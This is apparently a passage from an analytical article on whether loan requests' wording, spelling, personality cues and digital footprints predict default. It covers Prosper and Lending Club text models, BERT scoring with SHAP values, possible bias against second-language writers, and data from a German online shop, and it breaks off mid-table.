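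The interest rate is a demanding control because lenders had read the request before they bid, so the rate already reflects part of the information in it. The text still improved the forecast, which suggests that lenders had missed something. *The Way You Write Could Impact What You Pay for a Loan* (Sanchez, 2021) describes a study in which Gao, Lin and Sias reached a similar conclusion. Borrowers who wrote less readable loan requests paid higher rates, but not high enough to make up for their additional defaults.

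The photo coding makes it unlikely that the whole gain comes from demographic facts visible in the pictures, but it leaves other explanations open. A third of the funded requests had no picture, and for those borrowers the text may have been the model's best clue to age or gender. *What's in a Picture?* (Pope and Sydnor, 2009) treats both the pictures and the text on Prosper as signals of race, age and gender. Even with a picture, a coder can only guess, and three age brackets are coarse. A borrower who mentions a first job or a pension gives the model more information about age than the coder recorded.

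The controls also omit education, health and the number of children. Education is the most serious gap, because it plausibly affects both writing and income. Netzer and colleagues suggest that lenders can infer a borrower's education from the text. If so, part of the gain could come from education rather than personality.

Default is observed only for loans that were funded, and control variables cannot solve this selective labels problem. On Prosper, the selection involves race. Pope and Sydnor found that requests with a picture of a Black person were 25 to 35% less likely to receive funding than those of white people with similar credit profiles.

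### Words that went with default

Netzer and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in requests for loans that were repaid and loans that defaulted. "Reinvest" was 4.8 times as likely to appear in a repaid request as in a defaulted one, while "god" was twice as likely to appear in a defaulted one. Since 35% of all the loans defaulted, this means that roughly 10% of borrowers who wrote "reinvest" defaulted, compared with 52% of those who mentioned God.

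Borrowers who repaid wrote more about interest, tax and minimum payments, and about good prospects such as a graduation, a promotion or a wedding. They also made more comparisons and mentioned longer time spans. Borrowers who defaulted wrote more about payday loans, child support, divorce, stress, relatives and the near future. They more often explained themselves, asked for help, and thanked and blessed the lender. This comparison did not account for borrowers' finances, but a regression that did gave broadly similar results, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two analyses.

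The researchers also used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and found seven topics. Requests about work and school, reducing interest, and monthly payments were associated with repayment, while requests about family were associated with default.

Some of these words are informative for reasons unrelated to style. A borrower who mentions a payday loan discloses an expensive debt. "Payday loan" was among the most useful predictors even though the model also had the credit grade, so it probably conveys a financial fact that the grade doesn't reflect. The debt is close to a core feature. The relation between "God bless" and default depends much more on who happened to write that way on Prosper.

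At least one pattern depends on the website. Prosper recommended a list of monthly expenses for borrowers to cover in their requests, and Netzer and colleagues note that the topic of monthly expenses most likely reflects this list. Borrowers who detailed their expenses repaid more often. The researchers suggest that these borrowers may have been more organised or had nothing to hide. But if Prosper had filled in the list automatically, the same words would have appeared in every request and would not have helped predict repayment.

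Misspellings mattered little. In one regression with financial data and word categories, each additional misspelling lowered the odds of repayment by 1.3%, so three more would lower a repayment probability of 67% to about 66%. In the regression with topics, the effect was zero to two decimal places. Spelling may still be useful by itself, since the other variables may already cover what it conveys. But the typo flag in the example of 1,000 borrowers is a far stronger predictor than misspellings were on Prosper, at least once a model has the rest of the request.

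### From words to "extroverts and liars"

Netzer and colleagues conclude that defaulters wrote in the style of "extroverts and liars". They based this on the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that sorts almost 4,500 words into 64 categories. Schwartz and colleagues (2013) describe how researchers use such a dictionary in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*. Researchers put words like "nose", "hips" and "skin" into a body category, then count how often extraverts and introverts use them.

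Extraversion is one of the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. The others are openness to experience, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, whose opposite is emotional stability. Researchers usually measure these traits with questionnaires in which people rate themselves.

The researchers first calculated what share of each request fell into each category and related these shares to repayment, controlling for the financial and demographic data. Fourteen categories were statistically significantly related to repayment. The researchers then looked up earlier studies of how extraverts and liars use the same categories, and finally noted that defaulters' usage resembled both. For example, defaulters used more religious, body, social and motion words, as earlier studies had found extraverts do.

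The first step is sound, with minor reservations. If no category had any relation to default, about three of the 64 would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, so 14 is clearly more than chance would produce. The paper lists achievement words among its significant results, but the estimate, −2.75 with a standard error of 1.51, is not significant at that level.

The last step is much weaker because it reverses the direction of the earlier findings. If extraverts use slightly more social words, a person who uses many social words is only slightly more likely to be an extravert. How much more likely depends on the strength of the correlation. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (2022), a later meta-analysis of 31 samples totaling 85,724 people, measured these correlations. For each of the five traits, the strongest correlation between a LIWC category and the self-reported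 trait was between 0.08 and 0.14. Together, the 52 categories explained on average 5.1% of the differences in personality.

Its supplementary tables make it possible to repeat the matching with better data. They cover 12 of the 14 categories that predicted repayment on Prosper:

| Word category | Use by defaulters | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | more | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
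| Motion | more | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Religion | more | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Body | more | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Time | more | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Space | more | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Certainty | more | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Feeling | more | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Present tense | more | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Future tense | more | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Fillers | fewer | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
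| Negations | fewer | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The strongest correlation with extraversion in these rows is 0.08, for social words. If both quantities are normally distributed, about 52.5% of people who use more social words than average are also more extraverted than average, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

Extraversion has the sign that would support the argument in eight of the 12 rows. Agreeableness has it in ten, so the same method would support the conclusion that defaulters write like agreeable people. Conscientiousness also has it in eight, which would make defaulters more conscientious than repayers. That would be odd, because the least conscientious people in the Dutch household panel were in the most financial trouble. The comparison is rough, because the Prosper estimates hold other categories constant and the meta-analysis does not. But if one set of words fits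 three traits about equally well, we can't tell from it which of them the defaulters had.

The case for "liars" has a further problem, because four of the signs of lying that Netzer and colleagues list may mostly result from counting the same words twice: more motion, space and time words, and fewer relative words. LIWC groups motion, space and time words together as relativity, as in the word lists of *Examining the Phenomenon of Quarter-Life Crisis Through Artificial Intelligence*, a study of Twitter posts. If the relative words in the Prosper regression are this wider group, a motion word such as "go" counts twice. It raises the repayment score by 9.6 per unit as a relative word and lowers it by 9.5 as a motion word, so it has almost no effect. The same is true of time words (−9.5) and nearly true of space words (−8.3).

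Earlier research on deception is also inconsistent. The researchers cite one study in which liars wrote longer messages than honest people and another in which they wrote shorter dating profiles. Liars used "I" less often in several studies but more often in fake hotel reviews. No one checked whether any Prosper borrower had lied. The researchers do not claim that defaulters meant to deceive, and suggest that defaulters' writing style may reflect doubts about repaying. They also acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could influence both the text and repayment.

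### Does personality predict default?

Personality could affect repayment even if one interpretation of the words is wrong. The direct way to test this is to give borrowers a personality questionnaire. In a 2023 study of 3,564 borrowers from five countries or regions, Saul Fine compared scores on such a questionnaire with loan defaults. Default rates fell steadily as scores rose, and the scores improved on what traditional credit scores could predict. Fine, an organisational psychologist, is the founder and chief executive of Innovative Assessments, which sells a questionnaire for this purpose.

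The 2023 study compared the answers with loans that people had already taken out. *Character Counts* (Fine, 2024) criticises this design because the participants are usually volunteers among existing customers and their answers have no consequences for them. Missed payments may also influence the answers, since someone who has just missed several may be less inclined to agree that they organise their finances carefully.

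The 2024 study avoids these problems. Two online lenders gave the questionnaire to loan applicants, approved all participants regardless of their score, and recorded who fell at least 60 days behind. The questionnaire's AUC was 65.6% among 1,113 applicants in sub-Saharan Africa and 63.9% among 1,033 in Western Europe. Adding the questionnaire to the lenders' own scores raised the AUC from 71.6% to 74.7% in the first group and from 69.5% to 72.1% in the second. These gains are somewhat larger than the gain from text on Prosper, though the borrowers and loans are too different for a close comparison. *Character Counts* discloses that its author is affiliated with the test's publisher, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the test would be very useful.

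It is also unclear how far the score measures personality. Its 19 questions cover dependability, trustworthiness, accountability and self-control, and produce a single number. Some ask directly about money, such as whether "everyone withholds payments once in a while". Someone who agrees may be revealing a habit of paying late rather than a general trait. The evidence on individual traits also conflicts. Netzer and colleagues cite a study in which more conscientious people had lower credit scores, whereas the Dutch panel suggests they would have higher ones. There is decent evidence that something about character predicts default, but much less agreement on which trait it is.

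### Can a reader tell personality from text?

The other link is from the text to the trait. Language models can read whole sentences, so they might detect traits that word counts miss. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three models on interviews with 555 American adults who had also filled in a short Big Five questionnaire. The highest correlation with a self-reported trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded 0.15. The highest correlation with a single question was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". The models gave nearly the same answers when the researchers ran them again, so their errors were not random.

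Text length made a large difference. When Zhu and colleagues gave a model only 100 tokens (word pieces) of an interview, most correlations fell below 0.06, and the one for extraversion was negative. With 1,000 tokens, the highest correlation was 0.22. An average Prosper request is between these two lengths.

In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested how well five models could tell from essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts whether the writer had a given personality trait. A model recognised both people with the trait and people without it even moderately well in only 13 of 135 experiments. Extraversion, the trait that Netzer and colleagues ascribe to defaulters, was one of the two hardest to detect.

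Other researchers report better results. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 from Facebook posts, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a GPT-4 study that found strong agreement with questionnaires. In one experiment that Di Cursi and colleagues review, correlations averaged about 0.45 when a chatbot steered the conversation to assess the user's personality, but a loan request involves no such conversation. The models in the 2025 tests are well behind those of late 2026, and none was trained specifically for the task, so the 2025 results are not an upper limit. Even a much better model would still be limited by how much information a 200-word request contains, for example one about a leaking roof.

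In *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, word categories explained 38.5% of the differences in observers' personality ratings, compared with 5.1% for self-ratings. Words evidently shape readers' impressions of a writer far more than they predict the writer's own questionnaire answers. A lender who finds a loan request careless may be confident in that judgment for the same reason that readers of the error-filled job letters were.

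### How much of the prediction one trait could explain

A rough calculation shows how well a text could predict default if it were informative only through conscientiousness. It assumes that the text reveals conscientiousness with a correlation of 0.25, the best result in the interviews, and that conscientiousness relates to default as strongly as the questionnaire score did in Western Europe, also 0.25. The text's correlation with default is then 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. With normally distributed scores and a default rate of 35%, that gives an AUC of about 54%. Even with the 0.45 from the chatbot experiment, the AUC would be only about 57%, compared with 66.7% for the text on Prosper.

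The figures come from different groups of people, and a text could reveal several traits at once, so the calculation can't rule out personality as a major factor. But it makes it unlikely that a single Big Five trait accounts for most of what the Prosper model learned. Debts, family circumstances, education and the wording of the website's form are all plausible sources of the rest. The study shows that the text improved predictions of default on these loans over the financial data alone, but which trait the text revealed, if any, is a matter of interpretation.

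Balyuk and Davydenko report that in September 2013 Prosper removed borrowers' narratives and pictures, along with the option for lenders to ask questions. Later Prosper loans therefore cannot be used to test how long these patterns last.

Netzer and colleagues considered whether borrowers might learn to write like people who repay. They argued that this could happen only if the findings became widely known and borrowers had both a reason and the ability to change their writing. They accepted that borrowers have a strong reason but doubted that they have the ability, because people choose pronouns and tenses largely without thinking and find those choices hard to control. That argument was reasonable in 2019, when borrowers had to make the changes themselves, but Cong and colleagues have since had ChatGPT rewrite Prosper requests from the same months.

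## A language model trained on Lending Club defaults

The Prosper model counted words and word pairs, so it could not interpret whole sentences. A language model can, so it picks up more of both what a borrower means and how the borrower writes. In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (2024; final version 2025), Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo trained a language model on loan descriptions from the American platform Lending Club, with default as the only label, and then examined what its predictions depended on.

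Lending Club invited applicants to describe their loan. The study uses 119,101 loans with descriptions from April 2008 to March 2014, of which 15.27% ended in default. The descriptions average 37 words, compared with 208 on Prosper. The researchers deleted the website's standard prompt and the date stamp so the model could not use either. They compared the text with eight other facts known at application: income, debt relative to income, the amount requested, FICO credit score, length of employment, home ownership, state and the purpose of the loan.

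### Fine-tuning, frozen layers and folds

The language model was BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. It learned general patterns of English by predicting hidden words in a large collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of labelled examples, so the model doesn't have to learn English from loan requests. This version of BERT has 12 layers, each of which adjusts the numbers that represent a word based on the words around it. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo froze the weights of the first 11, so only BERT's last layer and a few new layers added after it learned from defaults. The last of the new layers produces a score between 0 and 1.

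Freezing the first 11 layers preserves BERT's general knowledge and makes the model less likely to memorise individual loans. It also limits the score to combinations of features that those layers already extract from ordinary English. This version of BERT converts text to lower case, so it can detect misspellings but not missing capital letters.

Because defaults were rare, the researchers gave errors on defaulters extra weight in training. The paper doesn't state the weights, but the median score is about 0.52, as one would expect if defaulters and repayers counted equally overall. On that assumption, a score s converts to a probability of default as follows:

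odds of default = s / (1 − s) × 0.1527 / 0.8473

A score of 0.5 then means an average risk of 15%, not 50%. A score of 0.4 means 11%, and one of 0.81 means 43%.

The researchers fed the score into XGBoost, a second model that adds up many decision trees. Scoring loans from BERT's own training data could leak information, because BERT might partly have memorised their outcomes, and XGBoost would then learn to give the score too much weight. The researchers therefore split the loans at random into five folds, trained BERT on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this with a fresh network for each fold. Every loan got its score from a network that had not been trained on it, and XGBoost used the same folds. But the scores come from five networks with different settings, so an extreme score may partly reflect which network produced it.

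### How much the descriptions added

| Information given to XGBoost | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word count, readability, polarity and subjectivity of the text | 53.09% |
| Purpose, home ownership, length of employment and state | 56.56% |
| BERT score | 57.14% |
| Income, debt, amount requested and credit score | 64.57% |
| All eight application variables | 65.75% |
| All eight application variables and the BERT score | 66.44% |

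The BERT score predicted default slightly better than four standard application variables together. Adding it to all eight variables raised the AUC by a small but statistically significant 0.7 points, or about seven more correctly ordered pairs in 1,000.

The gain may also be slightly overstated. For each version of XGBoost, the researchers tried about 3,000 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best average accuracy on the five validation folds. They don't describe a separate test set, so some of the gain could come from this search. However, they report a similar improvement in accuracy with a different tree-based model.

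On Prosper, the text added 1.9 points even though the model without text already included the interest rate. Longer requests are the most obvious explanation, but platforms may also differ in how well text predicts default. According to *Description-text related soft information in peer-to-peer lending* (2015), text-related factors hardly predicted default among funded loans on two European platforms.

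### Correlating the score with style measures

A cheap first check on a text model is to correlate its score with simple measures of style. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo did this for four such measures, and for the borrowers' finances:

| Variable | Rank correlation with the BERT score |
|---|---|
| Word count | −0.27 |
| Subjectivity | −0.19 |
| Readability | 0.15 |
| Polarity (positive sentiment) | −0.15 |
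| Credit score | −0.13 |
| Income | −0.10 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.06 |
| Amount requested | 0.00 |

Texts that were shorter, more matter-of-fact and easier to read tended to get higher risk scores. As the researchers conclude, the score is more closely related to linguistic features than to the financial variables, but all the correlations are weak. Word count has the strongest correlation and accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ranking. The style measures also overlap, since a six-word request probably contains few opinions.

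A correlation with length is not in itself evidence of a shortcut, because borrowers who wrote less did default slightly more often. If the score made the right allowance for length, its remaining errors would be unrelated to length, and then

corr(length, default) = corr(length, score) × corr(score, default)

Defaulters wrote 35.5 words on average and repayers 36.7, which implies a correlation of about −0.009 between length and default. If scores are roughly normally distributed, an AUC of 57.1% implies a correlation of about 0.09 between score and default. The score should then have a correlation of about −0.10 with length. The ordinary correlation (not the rank correlation in the table) is −0.20, so the score may penalise short requests about twice as much as the records justify. This evidence is weak because a few very long requests can distort the averages. The median lengths, 22 words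 for defaulters and 24 for repayers, suggest a somewhat stronger link between brevity and default.

None of the four measures counts spelling or grammar errors, which are the most important marker here. The readability formula uses sentence and word length, so it treats "belive" much like "believe". The evidence on errors comes from individual descriptions instead.

### The five highest scores

Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo print the five descriptions with the highest risk scores, from 0.80 to 0.86:

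- One borrower is getting divorced and needs furniture "because she getting everthing".
- Another writes "need help my bills" and mentions medications.
- A third has been supporting relatives and writes "i alway belive that the lord will", where the text breaks off.
- A fourth wants one monthly payment "insted of" several and signs off with "good dy".
- The fifth writes only "To consolidate debt. to pay off dept".

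Only the second borrower defaulted. The five descriptions with the lowest scores are mostly clean, and some are detailed. One lists monthly spending, including $52 for a mobile phone. One of these five borrowers defaulted, too.

Five loans are too few to show whether the score is useful at the top of its range. By the conversion above, the five highest scores correspond to default risks of 43 to 52%, so about two of the five borrowers should have defaulted, and one did. Even if those risks were exactly right, about a quarter of such groups of five would have one default or none. One default in five is also compatible with the average risk of 15%.

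The wording is more informative, because the researchers selected these texts by score alone. All five contain language errors, which would be unlikely if the score had nothing to do with them, although the paper doesn't report how common errors are in the other descriptions. The most suggestive comparison is between the fifth text, which scored 0.80, and the lowest-scoring text, "Debt consolidation with a lower APR", which scored 0.07. Both borrowers want to consolidate debt and say so in a few words. But the second borrower also shows some knowledge of interest rates, which could help explain the gap.

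The risky texts also differ from the safe ones in content. Divorce, relatives, religion and requests for help were all associated with default on Prosper, and all of them appear in these five texts. The list is also unrepresentative, since nearly all scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The features that raise a description's score to 0.85 may differ from those that separate 0.45 from 0.55.

### What SHAP values measure

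To find out how XGBoost used the score, the researchers calculated SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A SHAP value is the share of one prediction that the method credits to one feature. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint result among the players who produced it:

SHAP value of a feature = average, over all orders of revealing the features, of the change in the prediction when that feature is revealed

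Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of default for a borrower with no information about her, 30% given only her debts, 24% given only her BERT score, and 38% given both. Adding the debts first raises the prediction by 10 points, and the score then raises it by 8. In the other order, the score adds 4 points and the debts add 14. Each SHAP value is the feature's average contribution across the two orders, which is 12 points for the debts and 6 for the score. These add up to the full rise from 20% to 38%.

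In the Lending Club model, the SHAP values rose roughly in a straight line with the BERT score. Scores below 0.4 had SHAP values between −0.4 and −0.6 on the log-odds scale, which cut the odds of default by about a third to almost a half. Only scores above 0.7 raised the log-odds by as much. The score ranked third in XGBoost's own measure of feature importance, with 6% of the total, and income and debt became less important once the model included it.

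These results show how heavily XGBoost relied on the score, but not why BERT scored a particular description high or low, because XGBoost receives only the finished number. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, illustrate the problem with a simulated bank whose model takes a fraud score and a credit score as inputs. Explaining the bank's model shows only that both scores matter. When they traced the contributions back through the models that produced the scores, they found that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account. One could trace the BERT score back to individual word pieces in a similar way, but Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo did not, and they name the score's lack of transparency as a key limitation.

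Even a complete trace would not show whether a feature is safe to rely on. In an article in the SHAP software documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues describe simulated customers who were more likely to renew a subscription if they had reported more bugs. Reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, but customers who needed the product reported more of them. SHAP correctly showed that the model used bug reports, which were a proxy for need. The article warns that predictive models depend on people continuing to behave the same way.

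### The case for content

Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo argue that the score captures content as well as style. They contrast two loans that the model classified correctly. One borrower wanted a swimming pool, "nothing super fancy", and explained this in two short sentences. The description scored 0.37, and the borrower repaid. The other wrote a long paragraph about a $15,250 loan at 25.8% interest that was three months overdue, the cost of a mother's funeral, and several other debts. That description scored 0.686, and the borrower defaulted. Since short texts usually score as riskier, they take this pair as a sign that BERT analyses the text's content.

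The pair shows that the score isn't just a measure of length. The score could still reflect style, because the long text is full of errors, such as "situacion" and "the last mont", while the text about the pool is nearly clean. A model that based its score on the overdue loan and one that only detected bad spelling would rank these two borrowers in the same order.

The gains by loan purpose are open to the same doubt. Adding the score raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on defaulters and on repayers, by 9.22% for educational loans, 5.84% for moving, 3.84% for medical costs and 3.40% for small businesses. The researchers suggest that borrowers in these categories give details that bear on repayment, such as a field of study. Their examples fit this idea, but all of them are also fluently written. One applicant is a teacher paying for a certificate, and another wants to refinance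 a prosthetic limb that the insurer would not cover.

The largest gain, 9.22%, was for educational loans, but there were only 265 of them, of which about 45 defaulted. If accuracy for this group started near the overall level of 62%, the gain is less than 6 percentage points, which the model could achieve by classifying five more defaulters correctly. Educational loans also received lower risk scores than other loans, whether or not the borrower repaid, even though their default rate of 17.0% was slightly above average. The researchers interpret the low scores as a sign of lower risk, but the scores may be low because people who borrow for education write better.

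A stronger argument for content is that the score predicted default better than the four style measures did. But those measures omit spelling errors, so the difference could come from content, spelling or both. In *Credit Default Prediction from User-Generated Text* (Kriebel and Stitz, 2022), a simple network that averages the numerical representations of the words performed about as well as BERT on Lending Club texts. Averaging discards word order, so the models probably gained little from following whole sentences. They could still have used either content or style, because a single word can convey content, as "divorce" does, or style, if it is misspelled. Most likely, the score mixes content and style in proportions that neither study measured.

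### Correcting the spelling and scoring again

A direct test would be to correct only the spelling in each description and score the text again with the same network. If changing "everthing" to "everything" lowers the predicted risk, the score depended on the error. Comparing the AUC before and after the corrections would show how much of the score's accuracy came from spelling. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo do not report this experiment. Changing one feature of an input while keeping the rest the same is called a counterfactual edit, and researchers have developed systematic tests based on such edits.

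The correction has to fix the spelling without changing the content. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that language models substantially changed the content and meaning of essays they were asked to revise. If a lender used such a model to clean up loan requests, a change in the score could come from the corrected spelling or from the altered content. A spelling corrector that replaces one word at a time would be safer.

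Even then, the result would need careful interpretation, because a misspelling can also keep BERT from recognising a word. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) explain in *Noisy Text Data* that BERT splits words missing from its vocabulary into smaller pieces, so "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". When they replaced 5% of the characters in film reviews with neighbouring keys and fine-tuned BERT on the result, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.93 to 0.79. That amount of noise damages roughly one word in four, far more than in most loan requests, but even one misspelling can obscure an important word. Correcting "medcations" would both remove a sign of carelessness and reveal a medical expense. An experimenter could separate these effects by first correcting only words with little bearing on the loan, such as "alway".

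### Writers with another first language

If the score does depend on language errors, it could overstate the risk of lending to people who write in a second language. This is an inference from how errors relate to traits, as Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo have no data on borrowers' first languages. A missing article may suggest haste in a native speaker, but in someone who learned English as an adult it mostly reflects their first language. The borrower with the overdue loan mentions Nicaragua and spells "situacion" almost as in Spanish. That borrower did default, and the financial details alone would justify a high score. But a Spanish speaker who makes the same spelling error and has healthy finances might also be rated as risky.

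Immigrants' repayment records make such an error plausible. In *Immigration and Credit in America*, Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025) studied a large sample of American credit files and identified people who had received their Social Security number at 21 or later, most of whom are immigrants. When these people entered the credit market, their credit scores were on average 20 to 35 points higher than those of non-immigrants, and they continued to fall behind on payments less often. The sample is only a rough guide to second-language writers, because it excludes people without a Social Security number and many immigrants are native English speakers, but it gives no reason to expect second-language writers to default more often.

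A BERT model trained on defaults might learn by itself that second-language writers' errors don't signal a higher risk of default. It would need training data with enough such writers who repaid, and it would have to distinguish their errors from careless ones. If there were few such borrowers, or the two kinds of error looked alike, it would probably apply what it had learned from careless native speakers to everyone.

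Essay marking offers a partial parallel. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) compares a language model's marks for English essays by test-takers whom human raters had placed in the same ability band. The model gave below-average marks to native speakers of three East Asian languages and average or higher marks to native speakers of four European languages. Because the model judged writing quality and wasn't trained on repayment records, the size of the effect is weak evidence about lending.

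Correcting the spelling would solve only part of the problem, because second-language English also differs in grammar and word choice. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) tests language models on four versions of the same benchmark questions: clean, with typos, in simulated second-language English, and with both. A lender could test its model on loan requests in the same way. But to find out whether the score is unfair to real applicants, the lender would also need to know their first language and compare default rates between native and second-language speakers with the same score.

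## Device, email address and typing habits as predictors of unpaid bills

Even a customer who writes no loan request leaves surface markers, such as a mistyped email address or a sofa order placed at two in the morning. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) tested whether such markers, which they call a digital footprint, predict unpaid bills. Their data cover 270,399 purchases at a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop ships first and bills later, so each order is in effect a small short-term loan, averaging about €318.

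### From an overdue invoice to a recorded default

An order becomes a default in the data through these steps:

1. The customer registers with a name, postal address and email address and fills a basket worth more than €100.
2. The shop screens out false identities and recent bankruptcies. It then combines a credit bureau score with the footprint to predict the risk of default, and offers payment by invoice only if that risk is at most 10%.
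3. The shop sends the goods with an invoice, which the customer has 14 days to pay.
4. If no money arrives, the shop sends two reminders by email and a third by letter.
5. If the customer still doesn't pay, the shop passes the claim to a debt collection agency, on average 103 days after the order. This transfer is the recorded default.

Of the customers with a bureau score, 0.94% defaulted. Of the 15,580 whose credit history was too short for a score, 2.49% did.

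Like any hard outcome label, the transfer of a claim to the collection agency doesn't show why a customer failed to pay. The agency later recovers about 40% of the claims in full, so many of these customers could pay in the end. Among customers with a score, 9% of the defaults were fraud.

### Ten variables and their default rates

The footprint consists of ten variables that almost any website can record. These are the default rates among customers with a bureau score:

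| Variable | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the email address at the first attempt | error: 5.09% | no error: 0.88% |
| Name, street or city typed in lower case | yes: 2.14% | no: 0.84% |
| Device | phone: 2.14% | desktop: 0.74% |
| Time of purchase | midnight to 6 a.m.: 1.97% | 6 p.m. to midnight: 0.85% |
| Email provider | Yahoo: 1.96% | T-Online: 0.51% |
| Operating system | Android: 1.79% | iOS: 1.07% |
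| Number in the email address | yes: 1.41% | no: 0.84% |
| Customer's name in the email address | no: 1.24% | yes: 0.82% |
| Route to the shop | paid advertisement: 1.11% | partner site, such as a price comparison: 0.64% |
| Do-not-track setting | off: 0.94% | on: 0.88% |

Most of these differences persist in a logistic regression on all ten variables. An email error multiplies the odds of default by 5.25, and lower-case typing and buying at night each roughly double them. The do-not-track setting has no clear effect.

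Email errors have the largest effect, but they are rare. Only 3,500 customers made an error in their email address, which they had to correct before they could order. About 7.5% of defaulters made such an error, compared with 1.3% of customers who paid. For a yes/no flag, these rates give an AUC of only 53.1%, which matches the figure in the paper.

Android users defaulted about 40% more often than iOS users on the same kind of device. On phones, the default rates were 2.53% for Android and 1.80% for iOS, and on tablets they were 1.11% and 0.79%. The gap in the raw figures is larger, at 67%, because nearly three quarters of the iOS orders came from tablets, whose users defaulted less than phone users.

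### As accurate as a credit bureau score

The bureau score alone had an AUC of 68.3%, the footprint alone 69.6%, and the two together 73.6%. The difference between the first two is significant only at the 10% level, so the footprint predicted about as well as the score. Combining them added 5.3 points to the score's AUC because the two predictions have a correlation of only about 10%.

That correlation would probably be somewhat higher among all applicants. The shop accepted a customer with a poor footprint only if the bureau score was good enough to compensate, so the data contain few people who did badly on both.

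The gain is also larger than the 1.9 points that text added on Prosper, but this comparison overstates the footprint's advantage because Netzer and colleagues added the text to a full set of financial data, while Berg and colleagues added the footprint to a single score. A bank that also knows a customer's income and account history would presumably gain less from the footprint.

| Test | Bureau score | Footprint | Both |
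|---|---|---|---|
| Same orders for fitting and testing | 68.3% | 69.6% | 73.6% |
| Random halves, one for fitting and one for testing | 68.1% | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| Fitted on the first five months, tested on the last five | 69.1% | 69.2% | 73.9% |
| Default only if the agency also fails to recover the full sum | 69.2% | 72.3% | 75.7% |
| Fraud excluded | 68.1% | 69.1% | 73.0% |

The test on later orders is the most relevant to shortcuts. Berg and colleagues left a gap of five months between the two periods, because a real lender would have to wait to see who defaults. The AUC and the effects of the individual variables hardly changed. This is good evidence that the markers didn't drift on their own within about a year. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if customers knew that typing in lower case could get them refused credit, because these customers had little reason to suspect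 it.

Missed emails could also explain why the footprint predicts default, but they are unlikely to be the main reason. Two of the three reminders go out by email, so a customer with an old Yahoo account might not see them. The email provider would then predict default because of how the shop collects its money, even if it reflected no trait of the customer. The stricter definition of default helps test this, because customers who had only missed the reminders should mostly pay once the agency contacts them. The footprint should then predict the remaining defaults less well, but it predicted them better.

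The footprint was similarly accurate for men and women and for small and large orders. For customers without a bureau score, its AUC on held-out orders was 68.4%.

The footprint was evidently useful to the shop, whatever it was a proxy for. Berg and colleagues looked at a group of mostly large orders for which the shop already used the bureau score, before and after it added the footprint on 19 October 2015. Within six weeks, the default rate fell from 3.62% to 2.33%, while the share of customers offered an invoice rose slightly, from 39.0% to 40.1%. The shop made the change for everyone on the same day, so there is no control group, but a comparison around the same date a year later found no such drop.

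### Income, character and reputation

Berg and colleagues suggest that the variables act as proxies for income, character and reputation. They had no data on any of the three, so each interpretation depends on research about other people:

- **Income.** An American study found that owning an Apple mobile device is one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of incomes. T-Online addresses come with a paid internet package.
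- **Character.** Marketing research links personality to impulse buying, which could explain the defaults of customers who follow advertisements. The paper treats it as a reasonable assumption that the time of purchase reveals self-control.
- **Reputation.** Firms named after their owners perform better than others. The paper extends this finding to people who use their own name in an email address, and also puts typing errors and lower-case typing under this heading.

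The last extension is the most speculative, because an owner whose name is on the firm has a public reputation to lose, while few people will ever see the email address a customer gives to a furniture shop. Carelessness explains typing errors at least as well as indifference to reputation does. The income interpretation also has a problem, because if the device mainly indicates wealth, it is hard to explain why customers on iPhones defaulted more than twice as often as those on Windows desktops (1.80% against 0.74%).

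To test some alternative explanations, Berg and colleagues added age, gender, region, month, order value and type of furniture to the regression. The effects of the footprint variables stayed almost the same, so the footprint is more than a stand-in for age or gender.

They also split the variables by whether changing them would cost money. The device, the operating system and the choice between a paid and a free email provider had an AUC of 61.0%, compared with 67.4% for the remaining variables. They take this as suggestive evidence that the footprint contains more than financial information. But a variable that costs nothing to change could still be related to income. Typing in lower case is free, for instance, but people with less education might both do it more often and earn less.

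The paper states that it does not aim to identify a single explanation. Co-author Manju Puri went a little further in an interview for Fuqua School of Business' *What Your Email Address Says About Your Credit Worthiness*, saying that late-night, ad-driven purchases suggest impulsive behaviour. She may well be right, but nobody measured how impulsive these customers were.

### How easily a customer could change each marker

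The table ranks the markers roughly by how much effort customers would need to change them if they learned which ones count, from least to most. The last column gives the drop in the footprint model's AUC when each variable is left out.

| Marker | What the customer would do | Loss in AUC (points) |
|---|---|---|
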